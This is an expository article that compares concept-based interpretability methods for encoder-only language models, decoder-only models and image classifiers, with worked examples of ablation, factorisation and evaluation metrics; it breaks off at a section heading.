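# Whether concept-based interpretability methods carry over from encoder-only language models to decoder-only language models and image classifiers

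## What is a concept-based explanation, and how do the three kinds of model differ?

Concept-based explanation methods describe what a trained neural network does in terms of ideas a person can recognise, such as a topic, a tone or a visual texture. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely means anything to a reader. The methods look for patterns in the lists that match recognisable ideas, then measure how much each pattern affects the output. Researchers first applied them to image classifiers and later to text, developing many of them on encoder-only language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which take in a whole text at once and assign it a label. Most large language models today are decoder-only models such as Llama, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

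Poché (2026), in *Language Models' Interpretability*, uses the example of a classifier that assigns occupations to short biographies, and places four concepts between the text and the labels "nurse" and "surgeon": Feminine, HospitalCare, Surgery and Masculine. Given the sample text "He helps after surgery," a human reader might well guess "nurse", since helping after an operation is nursing work. But if both Surgery and Masculine count towards "surgeon" in the classifier, it may predict "surgeon". A concept-based explanation would show that the prediction depends partly on gender, which nobody wants in a tool for sorting job applicants. A method that only highlights influential words would mark "He" and "surgery", and the reader would have to work out why "He" mattered.

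### From activations to an explanation

We can write a classifier as f(x) = c(h(x)), where h maps the input x to an activation and c maps the activation to the output. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token or image patch. A concept is a human-understandable idea that a direction or cluster in the space of activations represents, and the concept vector is the vector that stands for it. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for concept-based explanations, divides the work into four steps.

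The first step is to choose where to cut the model in two, run a dataset through the first part, h, and keep the activations. With n texts and activations of length d, this gives a matrix A with n rows and d columns. Results can differ between layers. In *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) measured how much BERT's output changed on average when they switched off a concept. The change was about 0.150 for concepts from layers 3, 6 and 9, but about 0.058 for concepts from layer 12. They attributed the difference to granularity, since they used one activation for the whole text at layer 12 and one for each token at the earlier layers.

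The next step is to learn the concepts. Most methods approximate the activation matrix A as the product of two smaller matrices, A ≈ UV. Each of the k rows of V is a concept vector, and each row of U holds the coefficients that measure how much of each concept is present in one activation. The weighted sum ĥ = u₁v₁ + … + uₖvₖ then approximates a single activation h. The methods differ in the constraints they place on U and V. Clustering assigns each activation to exactly one concept. Non-negative matrix factorisation requires every entry in the matrices to be non-negative. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of concepts but allows only a few to have non-zero coefficients for any one activation.

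A row of V doesn't come with a label such as "surgery", so the third step is to interpret it. The simplest way is to list the words that activate the concept most strongly. Another is to have a language model propose a label. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared two such schemes by giving the explanations to a language model and asking it to predict the classifier's answers. Plain lists of five words led to better predictions than labels that OpenAI's o1 model had proposed and an automatic procedure had matched to the concepts. The researchers suspect that interpretation is the bottleneck of the whole approach. Failures are also hardest to trace at this step. Poché and colleagues point out in their account of the library that when a concept makes no sense to anyone, the problem may lie in the model, the concept space or the interpretation, and there is no good way to tell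 which.

The last step scores each concept's importance. One method multiplies the concept's coefficient by the gradient of the output with respect to that coefficient, which estimates the concept's contribution from the slope of c. Another removes the concept and measures how much the output changes. The two methods agree exactly where c is linear but may differ where it is not. Most of the results on encoders and decoders use removal.

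This pipeline assumes that the concepts are unknown at the start. In a supervised method, researchers choose a concept, such as "feminine", collect texts that express it and texts that do not, and train a linear classifier to separate their activations. The direction that separates them is the concept vector (also called a concept activation vector). The third step is unnecessary because the concept already has a name. However, a supervised method finds only the concepts researchers thought to look for, whereas a discovered concept might reveal that the occupation classifier uses gender when nobody had suspected it. Labelled examples of concepts are also hard to obtain and bring in the biases of whoever made them, as Poché and colleagues note in *ConSim*.

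Concept-based methods also differ in whether they explain a finished model or build the concepts into it. A concept bottleneck is a layer that every prediction must pass through and whose units stand for named concepts. These units are therefore always on the path to the output, whereas an explanation made after training can be wrong about the model it describes. But adding a bottleneck changes the model, and possibly its accuracy, so it doesn't help someone who wants to understand a classifier already in use. The two approaches overlap, because replacing h with its reconstruction ĥ and feeding that to c in effect inserts a bottleneck of discovered concepts.

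### Encoders, decoders and image classifiers

The pipeline needs only activations and a function c that turns them into an output, so in principle it fits any network. The kinds of model differ in which activation to take and what information it holds after training.

In an encoder-only model, the activation at every token can depend on the text on both sides. In "He helps after surgery.", the activation at "helps" can carry information about the surgery. Developers first train BERT to fill in hidden words, which rewards using context from both directions. They then fine-tune it on labelled examples together with a classification head, a small network that turns an activation into class scores. The head's input comes from the classification token ([CLS]), an extra token at the start of the text, so the rest of the text can affect the label only through the activation at that token.

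A decoder-only model computes the activation at each token from that token and the ones before it. The activation at "helps", for example, can't reflect "surgery", which comes later. Only the last token's activation can draw on the entire input, so the model makes its prediction from that activation. The training objective also differs, since the model learns to predict the next token at every position. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) apply one method to both kinds of model, using the classification token in the encoders and the token just before the label in the decoders.

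A decoder also has no natural list of classes. It outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, so to use it as a classifier, one has to consider only the tokens that name the labels. Zhao and colleagues met this problem with T5, an encoder-decoder model with a vocabulary of 32,128 tokens. They kept the words for the classes and pooled the probability of everything else under "Other", but some of the methods they compared still failed completely. Researchers can fine-tune a decoder on labelled examples, as with an encoder, or describe the task in a prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Studies of decoders do both, so a difference between a fine-tuned encoder and a prompted decoder may come from the fine-tuning rather than the architecture.

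Image classifiers learn from labelled images, typically by predicting the label. In a convolutional network, the activation at each position depends on a limited region of the image, which widens from layer to layer. In a vision Transformer, which treats image patches much as BERT treats words, the activation for each patch can depend on every other patch from the first layer onwards. A typical convolutional network averages the activations over all positions and passes the average to a final linear layer. A vision Transformer either does the same or uses a classification token. Both kinds of network therefore base their prediction on a single vector that summarises the whole image, so in this respect image classifiers are more like BERT than Llama.

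### What the measures measure

Suppose that the pipeline has produced twenty concepts for the occupation classifier. Do they contain what the classifier uses? Recovery accuracy answers this by replacing each activation h with its reconstruction ĥ and counting how often the prediction stays the same:

recovery accuracy = share of inputs for which the top label of c(ĥ) equals the top label of c(h).

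The comparison is with the model's own predictions, not the true labels, so a set of concepts that reproduces all of a bad classifier's predictions, including its mistakes, scores 100%. Le Bail and colleagues prefer this measure to the plain distance between h and ĥ, on the grounds that much of what an activation contains is irrelevant to the label.

A set of concepts can recover nearly all of a model's predictions even when each concept has little effect on the output. Zhao and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to a BERT model that sorts news articles into four topics. Ten components recovered 99.79% of the predictions, but switching off one component changed the output probabilities by only 0.001 on average. Their own method, whose training explicitly rewards concepts that change the output, had nearly the same recovery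 accuracy, 99.90%, but an average change of 0.058.

Measuring the effect of a single concept requires ablation, which means removing the concept from the activation and running c again. The label-flip rate is the share of predictions that change, and the confidence change is how much the model's confidence in its prediction changes. Ablation can have a large effect on a decoder by one measure and almost none by the other. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) ablated concepts in a prompted Llama-2 model on the news task, and 35.4% of the labels flipped while confidence changed by only 0.028. This can happen if the leading labels were nearly tied before ablation, because a small shift in probability is then enough to change the prediction.

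The measured effect of removing a concept also depends on which inputs are averaged over. Suppose a concept is present in 5% of the biographies and removing it flips the label in 40% of those. Averaged over the whole dataset, the label-flip rate is only 2%, and the concept looks negligible. Le Bail and colleagues therefore distinguish a global average from a conditional one, which covers only the inputs where the concept is active, and they report the conditional figure in their main comparison. This choice favours methods whose concepts are rarely active. It isn't unfair, because the two averages measure different things, but a conditional rate from one study should not be compared directly with a global rate from another.

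### Three ways to remove a concept

"Removing a concept" sounds like one operation. In practice researchers use at least three.

Those who have a set of coefficients can set the coefficient of the unwanted concept to zero and rebuild the activation from the rest, which gives ĥ − uⱼvⱼ. Those who have only a concept vector v can subtract it, which gives h − v. Or they can project its direction out:

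h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

This takes away whatever part of h lies along v, however large or small, and leaves everything at right angles to v untouched.

Suppose the activation is h = (3, 1) and the concept vector for "surgery" is v = (2, 0). The classifier computes the score h₁ − 0.5h₂ and answers surgeon if the score is positive and nurse if it is negative. Before any ablation, the score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the answer is surgeon. For the projection, h · v = 6 and v · v = 4, so the part to remove is 1.5 times (2, 0), or (3, 0). The effect of setting the coefficient to zero depends on which other concept the method has learned, so the table gives two cases.

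| Operation | What remains | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.5 | surgeon |
| Subtract the vector | (1, 1) | 0.5 | surgeon |
| Project the direction out | (0, 1) | −0.5 | nurse |
| Zero the coefficient, other concept (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −0.5 | nurse |
| Zero the coefficient, other concept (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | surgeon |

Subtraction leaves the label unchanged and projection flips it, although the model, the input and the concept vector are the same. The reverse happens with h = (1, −1), where the original score is 1.5. Subtraction overshoots to (−1, −1), and the resulting score of −0.5 flips the label, while projection gives (0, −1) and a score of 0.5, which leaves the label unchanged. Zeroing can agree with either, because the amount of "surgery" in h depends on what else the method can build h from. Label-flip rates obtained with different operations therefore cannot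 be compared directly.

One pair of experiments comes close to testing how much the choice between subtraction and projection matters in real models. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, clustered the activations of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, used each cluster's average as its concept vector and subtracted that vector from the last-layer classification token. This flipped 43.98% of the predictions on movie-review sentiment and 46.44% on toxic comments. The 2026 study by Yu and colleagues used the same clustering method on the same two tasks, again with RoBERTa, but replaced subtraction with projection. It flipped 35.0% and 47.7%. The two studies fine-tuned their models separately, so the nine-point gap on movie reviews may not be due to the operation alone. Still, the results are much closer than the toy example would suggest.

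A plausible reason is that the concept vector here is an average of entire activations. If a text's activation lies close to the average of its own cluster, subtracting that average or projecting it out leaves almost nothing. The classification head then receives a nearly empty vector and should give nearly every text the same label. In a task with two classes of equal size, that would flip about half the predictions and lower accuracy to about 50%. Accuracy after subtraction was 55.91% on the reviews and 51.78% on the comments, roughly what one would expect if subtraction had erased the whole activation instead of one idea in it. But only 8.83% of the labels flipped on a third task, language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), which counts against this explanation.

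As a control in the 2024 study, Yu and colleagues also subtracted random vectors of the same length, which flipped fewer than 1% of the predictions on every task. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would flip the predictions. But a random vector in a space of several hundred dimensions is almost at right angles to the activation, so subtracting it leaves the original content in place. The control therefore doesn't help determine whether the concept matters or the concept vector just makes up most of the activation.

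The choice can make a much larger difference with sparse autoencoders. In the 2026 study, Yu and colleagues took the most active feature for each token in a Qwen model, a decoder, and ablated it in two ways. Confidence on the news task changed by 0.338 when they removed the average activation of all tokens that share the feature, and by 0.030 when they set the feature to zero and decoded the result. The results were much closer on toxic comments (0.093 and 0.103) and movie reviews (0.058 and 0.043). The two procedures differ in their vectors as well as their operation, so the elevenfold gap on news cannot be attributed to the operation alone.

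## How do the methods made for text encoders work?

Methods made for text encoders find concepts by clustering activations, by factorising a matrix of them, or by training a small network to choose concept vectors that reproduce the model's output. All depend on features that BERT and RoBERTa have and other models may lack. To compare clustering with factorisation, we can imagine a fine-tuned RoBERTa that labels this invented film review negative: "The cast is wonderful from start to finish. But the plot drags, and I nearly fell asleep."

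### Clustering words by their context

An encoder computes a new activation vector for a word each time it occurs, and that vector depends on the surrounding text. "Drags" therefore gets different vectors in "the plot drags" and "she drags the suitcase upstairs". If words used in similar ways have vectors that are close together, a cluster of vectors may amount to a concept. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) looked for such clusters in a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned for a task.

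They ran news sentences through the model and kept one vector per word at each layer, averaging where BERT had split a word into pieces. They then applied Ward clustering, which starts with every vector in a cluster of its own and keeps merging whichever pair of clusters adds least to the total spread within clusters. For two clusters with n and m members and averages a and b, a merger adds

(nm / (n + m)) ‖a − b‖²

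The method gives priority to merging clusters whose averages are close, and two large clusters must be closer together than two small ones to get the same priority. Dalvi and colleagues stopped merging at 1,000 clusters. Because memory use grows with the square of the number of vectors, they cut the sample to about 210,000 words by removing function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times.

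Annotators read 279 of the clusters from the last layer and found a meaningful common property in 243 of them (87.1%). Some clusters were finer than any standard grammatical category. One contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and the nearest cluster to it contained decimals used for sums of money. Another contained "housekeeper" and "Maid" along with "Mothers" and "Granny", even where the sentence gave no sign of anyone's gender. Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a single part of speech, or 50% with coarser categories, so a predefined list of grammatical concepts would have missed at least half.

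Clusters like these show which words BERT groups together, but not whether a classifier built on BERT uses those groups to predict a label.

### From a cluster to an explanation

LACOAT (latent concept attribution), introduced by Yu and colleagues in 2024, connects the clusters to individual predictions. It first applies the same Ward clustering to a fine-tuned model and the data for its task. For film reviews, they used 400 clusters. They dropped words that occurred fewer than five times and kept 20 random occurrences of each remaining word, assuming that a word has at most 20 distinct facets. They describe these settings as in line with the 2022 study, but that study filtered out frequent words rather than rare ones. Its filter would remove sentiment words like "bad" and "excellent", which occur far more than ten times in any large collection of film reviews.

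They also clustered the classification token's activation for each review together with the word activations, so a cluster can contain words, whole reviews, or both.

Given a new review, LACOAT next has to find the tokens that mattered for the prediction. It uses integrated gradients. An ordinary gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activations, and it can be close to zero when the model is already certain, even if the token was decisive. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, here a vector of zeros, to the actual activations. If z collects the activations of all tokens at one layer and F(z) is the output, the share of coordinate i is

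zᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂zᵢ)(αz) dα

These shares add up to F(z) − F(0), the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. LACOAT approximates the integral in 500 steps and keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together make up half the total attribution.

A logistic regression classifier then assigns each of these tokens to a cluster. Dalvi and colleagues had found that a simpler method, choosing the cluster with the nearest average, was inaccurate because the clusters have irregular shapes. On held-out activations from BERT's last layer in the film-review task, the classifier picked the right cluster 68.24% of the time, and the right cluster was among its top five predictions 94.24% of the time. Yu and colleagues attribute the errors to last-layer clusters lying close together. A last-layer explanation may therefore show a neighbouring cluster instead of the right one.

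Finally, ChatGPT writes a short summary of what the review and the cluster have in common. The researchers left the predicted label out of the prompt because, when they included it, ChatGPT justified it whether or not it was correct.

For the invented review, the explanation would depend on the layer. At the embedding layer, the most salient token might be "drags", and its cluster might contain verbs of all kinds, regardless of sentiment. At a middle layer, the same token might fall in a cluster of words that reviewers use to complain. At the last layer, the only salient token is the classification token, because the head takes only that token as input, so the gradient for every other token is exactly zero. The explanation is then a group of training reviews, perhaps ones that praise the actors and complain about the script, and the reader has to work out what they share.

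LACOAT therefore relies on two properties of an encoder. First, a word's activation can reflect the text on both sides of it, so the activation for "drags" can be close to those of other complaints even if the words that make it a complaint come later. Second, the classification token represents the whole review as one vector, which LACOAT can cluster like any other activation.

In RoBERTa's last layer, 380 of the 400 clusters came almost entirely from reviews with the same label, compared with 45 at the embedding layer. The cluster that matched the most salient token had the predicted label more than 99% of the time. This is good evidence that LACOAT selects relevant clusters, but it also means that a concept from the last layer may carry little information beyond the label. In the same study, an ablation that subtracted the chosen cluster's average flipped nearly half of the predictions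 on sentiment and toxicity. But if the cluster in effect stands for "negative review", removing it should change the label whether or not the model uses a more specific concept, such as dull plots.

Far fewer predictions flipped on language inference, and accuracy fell only from 87.69% to 82.08%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the evidence in this task is spread over several concepts, so that removing one leaves the others to support the prediction.

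In a test with 50 predictions and four annotators, the majority judged that the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases. ChatGPT's summary helped in only 17 and made no difference in 29. A cluster with mixed content can also be a sign that the prediction is wrong. For example, BERT labelled one negative review positive, and its cluster contained both praise and criticism. When the researchers replaced "laughing" with "kidding", BERT labelled the review correctly and the explanation changed to a cluster of critical reviews.

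### Factorising the activations of sentences

Clustering puts the invented review in one group, although it contains both praise and complaint. Factorisation can represent a text as a mix of several concepts in different amounts. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) adapted a factorisation method from image classifiers to text.

To explain negative predictions, COCKATIEL takes reviews that the model labels negative, splits them into excerpts such as sentences, and runs each excerpt through the model separately. The activations come from inside RoBERTa's classification head, where the researchers added a step that sets negative values to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then finds

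minimise ½ ‖A − UV‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0

Each row of A is the activation of one excerpt. Because no entry can be negative, concepts can't cancel each other out, so each excerpt tends to be a sum of a few distinct parts.

COCKATIEL ranks the concepts by their total Sobol indices, a measure from the statistics of complex simulations. It multiplies the coefficient of each concept by a random number, called a mask, rebuilds the activation and runs the rest of the classifier. Repeating this many times shows how much the output Y varies and which concepts are responsible. If Mⱼ is the mask for concept j and M₋ⱼ stands for all the other masks, the total index is

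Sⱼ = E[ Var(Y | M₋ⱼ) ] / Var(Y)

It is the variance of the output when Mⱼ alone varies and the other masks are held fixed, averaged over many settings of the other masks and divided by the output's overall variance.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only when two concepts are both present, and each mask is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is 1 in a quarter of the cases, so its variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. When the second concept is absent, varying the first doesn't change the output. When the second is present, varying the first gives the output a variance of 1/4. The average of these two variances is 1/8, so the index of the first concept is (1/8) / (3/16) = 2/3. The second concept has the same index, and the two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the concepts.

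An ordinary ablation would miss some of this. Removing the first concept changes the output from 1 to 0 in a text that contains both concepts, but has no effect in a text that lacks the second. The Sobol index averages over both situations. However, many of the masked activations may be unlike any that a real sentence produces, and the classifier's response to them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

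The remaining step is to find the concept in the text. COCKATIEL uses occlusion: it removes a word or clause, runs the model again and recalculates the coefficient while keeping V fixed. The influence of the removed element is the drop in the coefficient,

φ = u(excerpt) − u(excerpt without the element)

In the film reviews, Jourdan and colleagues found concepts for the negative class that they named "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring/stupid movie". Suppose the second sentence of the invented review has a coefficient of 0.9 for "boring/stupid movie" and 0.3 for "middling movie". If removing "I nearly fell asleep" lowers the 0.9 to 0.4, the clause has an influence of 0.5, and COCKATIEL highlights it strongly in that concept's colour. The sentence about the wonderful cast would probably get low coefficients for both concepts. The concepts come from reviews that the model labelled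 negative, so praise can appear in the explanation only if it is common enough in those reviews to form a concept of its own.

The two methods would explain the same prediction quite differently. LACOAT shows the reader training reviews that resemble this one, and the reader can notice that they also combine good acting with a poor script. COCKATIEL shows a named idea, how strongly it is present, how much it matters for negative predictions in general, and which words express it. The researchers chose the names after reading the highlighted passages, and someone else might have chosen different ones.

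Yu and colleagues compared LACOAT and COCKATIEL, along with integrated gradients applied to individual words. Averaged over four annotators, LACOAT's explanation ranked at least as high as both others for 89% of samples. However, annotators could give several methods the same rank, and they saw LACOAT's clusters from three layers but COCKATIEL's concepts from only one. The result therefore doesn't establish that clusters are easier to understand than factors.

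The main test of whether people would recognise COCKATIEL's concepts used beer reviews. Jourdan and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict whether the overall rating was above 3 out of 5, then checked whether any concept picked out the passages that human annotators had marked as being about appearance, aroma, palate or taste. With 20 concepts, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 47.0%, ranging from 69.4% for appearance to 32.4% for palate. The best earlier method in their comparison, ConRAT, which builds concepts into the model during training, reached 40.9%. The 47.0% is somewhat flattering, because they chose the best-matching concept for each aspect using the same annotations that they scored it on.

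Removing concepts one after another from film-review activations tests whether the classifier uses them, which a match with human annotations doesn't show. The model's output fell fastest when concepts were removed from highest to lowest Sobol index, more slowly in random order, and slowest in the reverse order. The index therefore ranks the concepts by their effect on the classifier, at least when the classifier runs on reconstructed activations.

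COCKATIEL depends on the classification head more than on any property of individual words. The head turns the classification token into a single vector for the whole excerpt, so the matrix needs only one row per excerpt. Since the classification token can carry information from every word, occlusion works the same way wherever the occluded word is in the excerpt.

### Learning a complete set of concepts

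Neither Ward clustering nor matrix factorisation takes the classifier's output into account when finding concepts, so both may leave out something the classifier needs. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which judging concepts one at a time is bound to fail. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. Knowing whether one of them is present allows no better than a random guess at the output, but knowing about both determines it. The paper therefore scores the set of concepts as a whole.

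Their method, ConceptSHAP, compares the activation hₜ of each part of the input with each concept vector vⱼ. If the product hₜ · vⱼ is above a threshold, it becomes the concept's score for that part, and otherwise the score is zero. A small network g then tries to rebuild the activations from the scores s(x) alone. The completeness of a set of concepts is

completeness = (accuracy of c(g(s(x))) − chance) / (accuracy of f(x) − chance)

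using the best g that training can find. Unlike recovery accuracy, both accuracies refer to the true labels. A score of 0 means that the concepts do no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that they support the same accuracy as the full activations. If a model is 90% accurate on two equally common classes, a completeness of 0.97 corresponds to 88.8% accuracy.

ConceptSHAP learns the concept vectors and g together. Its objective is to maximise

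log P(y | c(g(s(x)))) + λ₁ · closeness − λ₂ · overlap

The first term rewards concepts that lead to the correct label y. Closeness is the average product of each concept vector with its nearest activations, and it keeps every concept near real examples. Overlap is the average product of pairs of different concept vectors, and penalising it discourages duplicates.

Each concept's importance is its Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result among contributors that comes from game theory. For a set of k concepts, writing η for completeness,

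importance of j = Σ over S of [(k − |S| − 1)! |S|! / k!] · [η(S with j) − η(S)]

where S runs over every subset that does not contain j. This is the average gain in completeness from adding concept j, taken over all the orders in which one could add the concepts. In the example with two concepts, whichever comes first gains 0 and whichever comes second gains 1, so each has an importance of 0.5.

Yeh and colleagues applied this to film reviews with a four-layer convolutional network, so their text result doesn't come from a Transformer encoder. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. The concept that contributed most to this, at 0.306, gathered phrases with words such as "not", "too" and "even". A concept built around "worst" and "awful" came second at 0.280. But adding typical phrases from the second concept to the end of each review lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while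 adding phrases from the first lowered it only to 0.364. A concept that contributes more to completeness can therefore have less effect on the output. The researchers suggest that words like "not" help to identify mildly negative reviews that contain no harsh words.

### Rewarding concepts that change the prediction

HI-Concept builds on ConceptSHAP but adds the concepts' effect on the model's output to the training objective. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) motivate this with the phrase "hot mess" in *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, the published version of the 2023 study. In reviews that contain this phrase, the word "hot" is correlated with a negative label. A method might therefore propose "weather" as a concept that explains negative predictions, even if removing everything related to weather would not change any prediction.

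With ĥ = g(s(x)) as the reconstruction, HI-Concept minimises

L = L_rec + L_reg + λₑ L_enc + λ_c L_cau

The four terms are:

| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| L_rec | −Σ_b c(h)_b log c(ĥ)_b, summed over classes b | reproduce the model's class probabilities |
| L_reg | −λ₁ · closeness + λ₂ · overlap | keep concepts near real examples and distinct |
| L_enc | ‖h − ĥ‖² / d, where d is the length of h | reproduce the activation itself |
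| L_cau | −Σ \|c(ĥ without concept j) − c(ĥ)\|, summed over inputs and removed concepts j | make removals change the output |

The first term uses the model's own probabilities as its target, whereas ConceptSHAP uses the true labels. The last term is the new causal term. Its minus sign makes the loss fall as the effect of removing a concept grows.

The reconstruction and causal objectives conflict, and training on both from the start usually gives low accuracy. Zhao and colleagues therefore add the causal term halfway through training, then freeze g and adjust only the concept vectors. They also exempt one concept from the causal term so that it can hold context needed for reconstruction but not for the explanation.

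On film reviews with a fine-tuned BERT, removing a concept changed the output by an average of 0.099 for HI-Concept and 0.050 for ConceptSHAP, but HI-Concept's recovery accuracy was slightly lower (92.97% against 95.84%). On the news task, the researchers tested the causal term more directly by training HI-Concept with and without it. Without the term, the average effect was half as large (0.029 instead of 0.058) and recovery accuracy was practically unchanged, so the term evidently works as intended.

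It is less clear that the resulting concepts are closer to what BERT actually uses. The training objective and the evaluation reward nearly the same quantity, so training partly guarantees a good evaluation result. The measured effect of removing a concept also passes through g, a network that BERT itself never runs. Once g is frozen, the concept vectors can drift towards directions in which small changes to the scores produce large changes in ĥ. A concept could then have a large effect in the reconstruction without having a comparable role in BERT.

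Four human annotators read 100 news articles with BERT's predicted labels and chose up to three words in each that they thought had caused the label. HI-Concept gave these words an average importance of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. In one case, BERT labelled an article about a basketball match between the United States and Spain "Sports" when the correct label was "World". ConceptSHAP's main concept highlighted phrases such as "as expected" and "on thursday", while HI-Concept's highlighted "dream team" and "game". These are more plausible causes, but the annotators could only judge what would have persuaded them, and BERT may have relied on something else.

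A single activation for the whole text doesn't score individual words, so highlighting them takes an extra step here. Zhao and colleagues compute word scores with an existing technique that traces importance back through the layers of a Transformer.

With the classification token, g has to rebuild only one vector for each text. ConceptSHAP's completeness score requires a known level of chance, and HI-Concept's causal term compares class probabilities before and after each removal. A classification head with two or four outputs makes both easy to compute repeatedly during training. Even so, the method handles only a small number of concepts. In the news task, five concepts gave the largest effect and ten gave better recovery, but with 50 or 100 the concept model failed to learn.

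## Which activations in a decoder should the concepts be extracted from?

A decoder-only model has no classification token, and its activation at a token can't reflect later words. In "The film was not good", an encoder's activation at "film" can reflect the negative opinion. But at every layer, a decoder computes its activation at "film" from only "The" and "film", so that activation is the same in "The film was not good", "The film was wonderful" and "The film was two hours long".

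This affects every method that clusters words by their context. An encoder can place "film" near words of praise in one review and near complaints in another. In a decoder, the three occurrences above have the same activation, so no clustering method can separate them. The activation may not even distinguish between senses of a word, since "bank" has the same activation in "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed". A decoder's activations still reflect the preceding words, and English tends to put "not" before the word it negates, so the decoder can represent the whole verdict at "good" or later, but no earlier.

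How much the choice of activations matters probably depends on the concept. Yu and colleagues (2026) learned concepts from the last-layer activations of Qwen2.5-3B, a decoder, on news articles. One concept grouped baseball players ("Sheffield", "Ramirez", "Jeter") and another football clubs ("Everton", "Arsenal", "Chelsea"). Word-level concepts can evidently be found in a decoder when the word itself indicates the topic. A player's name suggests sport whatever comes after it, but a reader can't tell from the word "film" alone whether the reviewer liked the film.

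The order of a prompt matters because a decoder computes the activations at each word from only that word and the ones before it. If a review comes first and the question second, the activations at the review's words are the same whether the question is about sentiment, genre or spelling, so concepts learned from those words can't be specific to the task. Putting the question first removes this limit, although it may also change the model's answers.

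### The position where the label is due

The obvious substitute for the classification token is the last token before the answer, such as the colon in an input that ends with "Sentiment:". Le Bail and colleagues use this token's activations for their sparse autoencoder, ClassifSAE. They argue that information about the whole sentence accumulates there across the model's layers.

If concepts are extracted only from the final activation, each text contributes one activation instead of one for every word. General-purpose sparse autoencoders need activations from a very large and varied collection of text, but Le Bail and colleagues estimate that theirs needs only 10,000 to 100,000 sentences from the classification task. Occlusion also carries over from encoders, because the final activation can reflect every word.

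Yu and colleagues take the decision from the final token of the prompt, which is the same position when the label comes next, but they also learn concepts from the words of the text. Their method, VQLC (vector quantized latent concepts), assigns each activation to the nearest of a fixed set of learned vectors and shows the reader which words share a concept with the final token. This works only if the final token's activation is comparable to those of ordinary words. In the last layer, the model uses the final token's activation to predict a label and a word's activation to predict the next word of the text, so a list of words may poorly describe what the final token represents.

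VQLC's sampling may also leave out some of the most informative positions. A decoder could use the activation at a full stop to summarise the sentence, because the full stop comes after all the other words. But VQLC samples tokens as LACOAT does, so it keeps only 20 activations from thousands of full stops. Yu and colleagues also remove punctuation and common function words from the lists they show and evaluate, so a concept made up mostly of full stops after negative sentences would look almost empty in those lists. These choices matter less in an encoder, where the activations of the sentence's words can hold the same summary.

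### Removing a concept from one activation

*TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) names the first predicted token as another readout for decoders such as Llama. This could mean the activation that produces the token, which again belongs to the last position of the input. It could also mean the activation computed after the model takes the predicted token as input. That activation would contain the label itself, so concepts could appear to explain a decision when they only repeat it. The experiments don't settle which reading is meant, because they cover three encoders (RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa) and T5, an encoder-decoder model, but no decoder-only model.

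TaCo was designed to remove a sensitive attribute from the activation that a classifier uses. It was tested on about 440,000 biographies covering 28 occupations, with gender as the attribute. Deleting names and pronouns from the text isn't enough to hide gender. A RoBERTa trained to predict it was right 99% of the time on the original biographies and 90% of the time without names and pronouns.

The first step factorises the activations of all the biographies together, whereas COCKATIEL works on one class at a time. One of the options is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the activation matrix as a sum with the largest terms first:

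A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vⱼ is a concept vector at right angles to all the others, uⱼ lists how strongly the concept is present in each biography, and σⱼ is the size of the term. TaCo keeps the first 20 terms. It then trains one small network to predict gender from the activations and another to predict occupation, and computes each concept's total Sobol index for both. Three of the concepts from RoBERTa show how different the two indices can be:

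| Concept | Index for gender | Index for occupation | Ratio | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 5% | 6.4 | pronouns such as "he" and "she" |
| 8 | 16% | 12% | 1.3 | gender-imbalanced occupations, such as dietitian |
| 19 | 12% | 33% | 0.4 | professors |

TaCo removes concepts in descending order of this ratio, rebuilds the activations from the remaining concepts and trains a new occupation classifier on them. Removing concept 1 should reduce accuracy only slightly, while removing concept 8 also removes information about occupations. Because the concept vectors are orthogonal, setting a coefficient to zero gives the same result as projecting out the direction. Independent component analysis, another option, lacks this property and removed gender less effectively.

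A two-layer network could recover less gender information after TaCo than after earlier methods, with little loss of accuracy in predicting occupations. Jourdan and colleagues conclude that no model can recover what they removed. That is true of the removed directions, but the remaining directions can still contain gender information, as the 12% for concept 19 suggests. TaCo also compresses each activation from 768 numbers (512 in T5) to 20 before removing any concept, so compression may account for some of the lost gender information.

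Principal component analysis gave the best erasure, but when the researchers highlighted the words associated with its concepts, they could not make sense of them, whereas they found the SVD concepts clear. This is surprising, because principal component analysis amounts to SVD after subtracting the average activation. The researchers examined only three SVD concepts closely in each of two models, so the difference in clarity may not hold generally.

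TaCo trains its own classifiers on the extracted activations, so a decoder version wouldn't need the decoder to have a list of classes. But removing a concept from a single position would achieve less than in an encoder, where the classification head receives only the classification token. A label such as "software engineer" takes more than one token. Even if TaCo removes gender from the position that produces the first token, the decoder can attend to "she" in the biography again when it produces the second.

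### Every token

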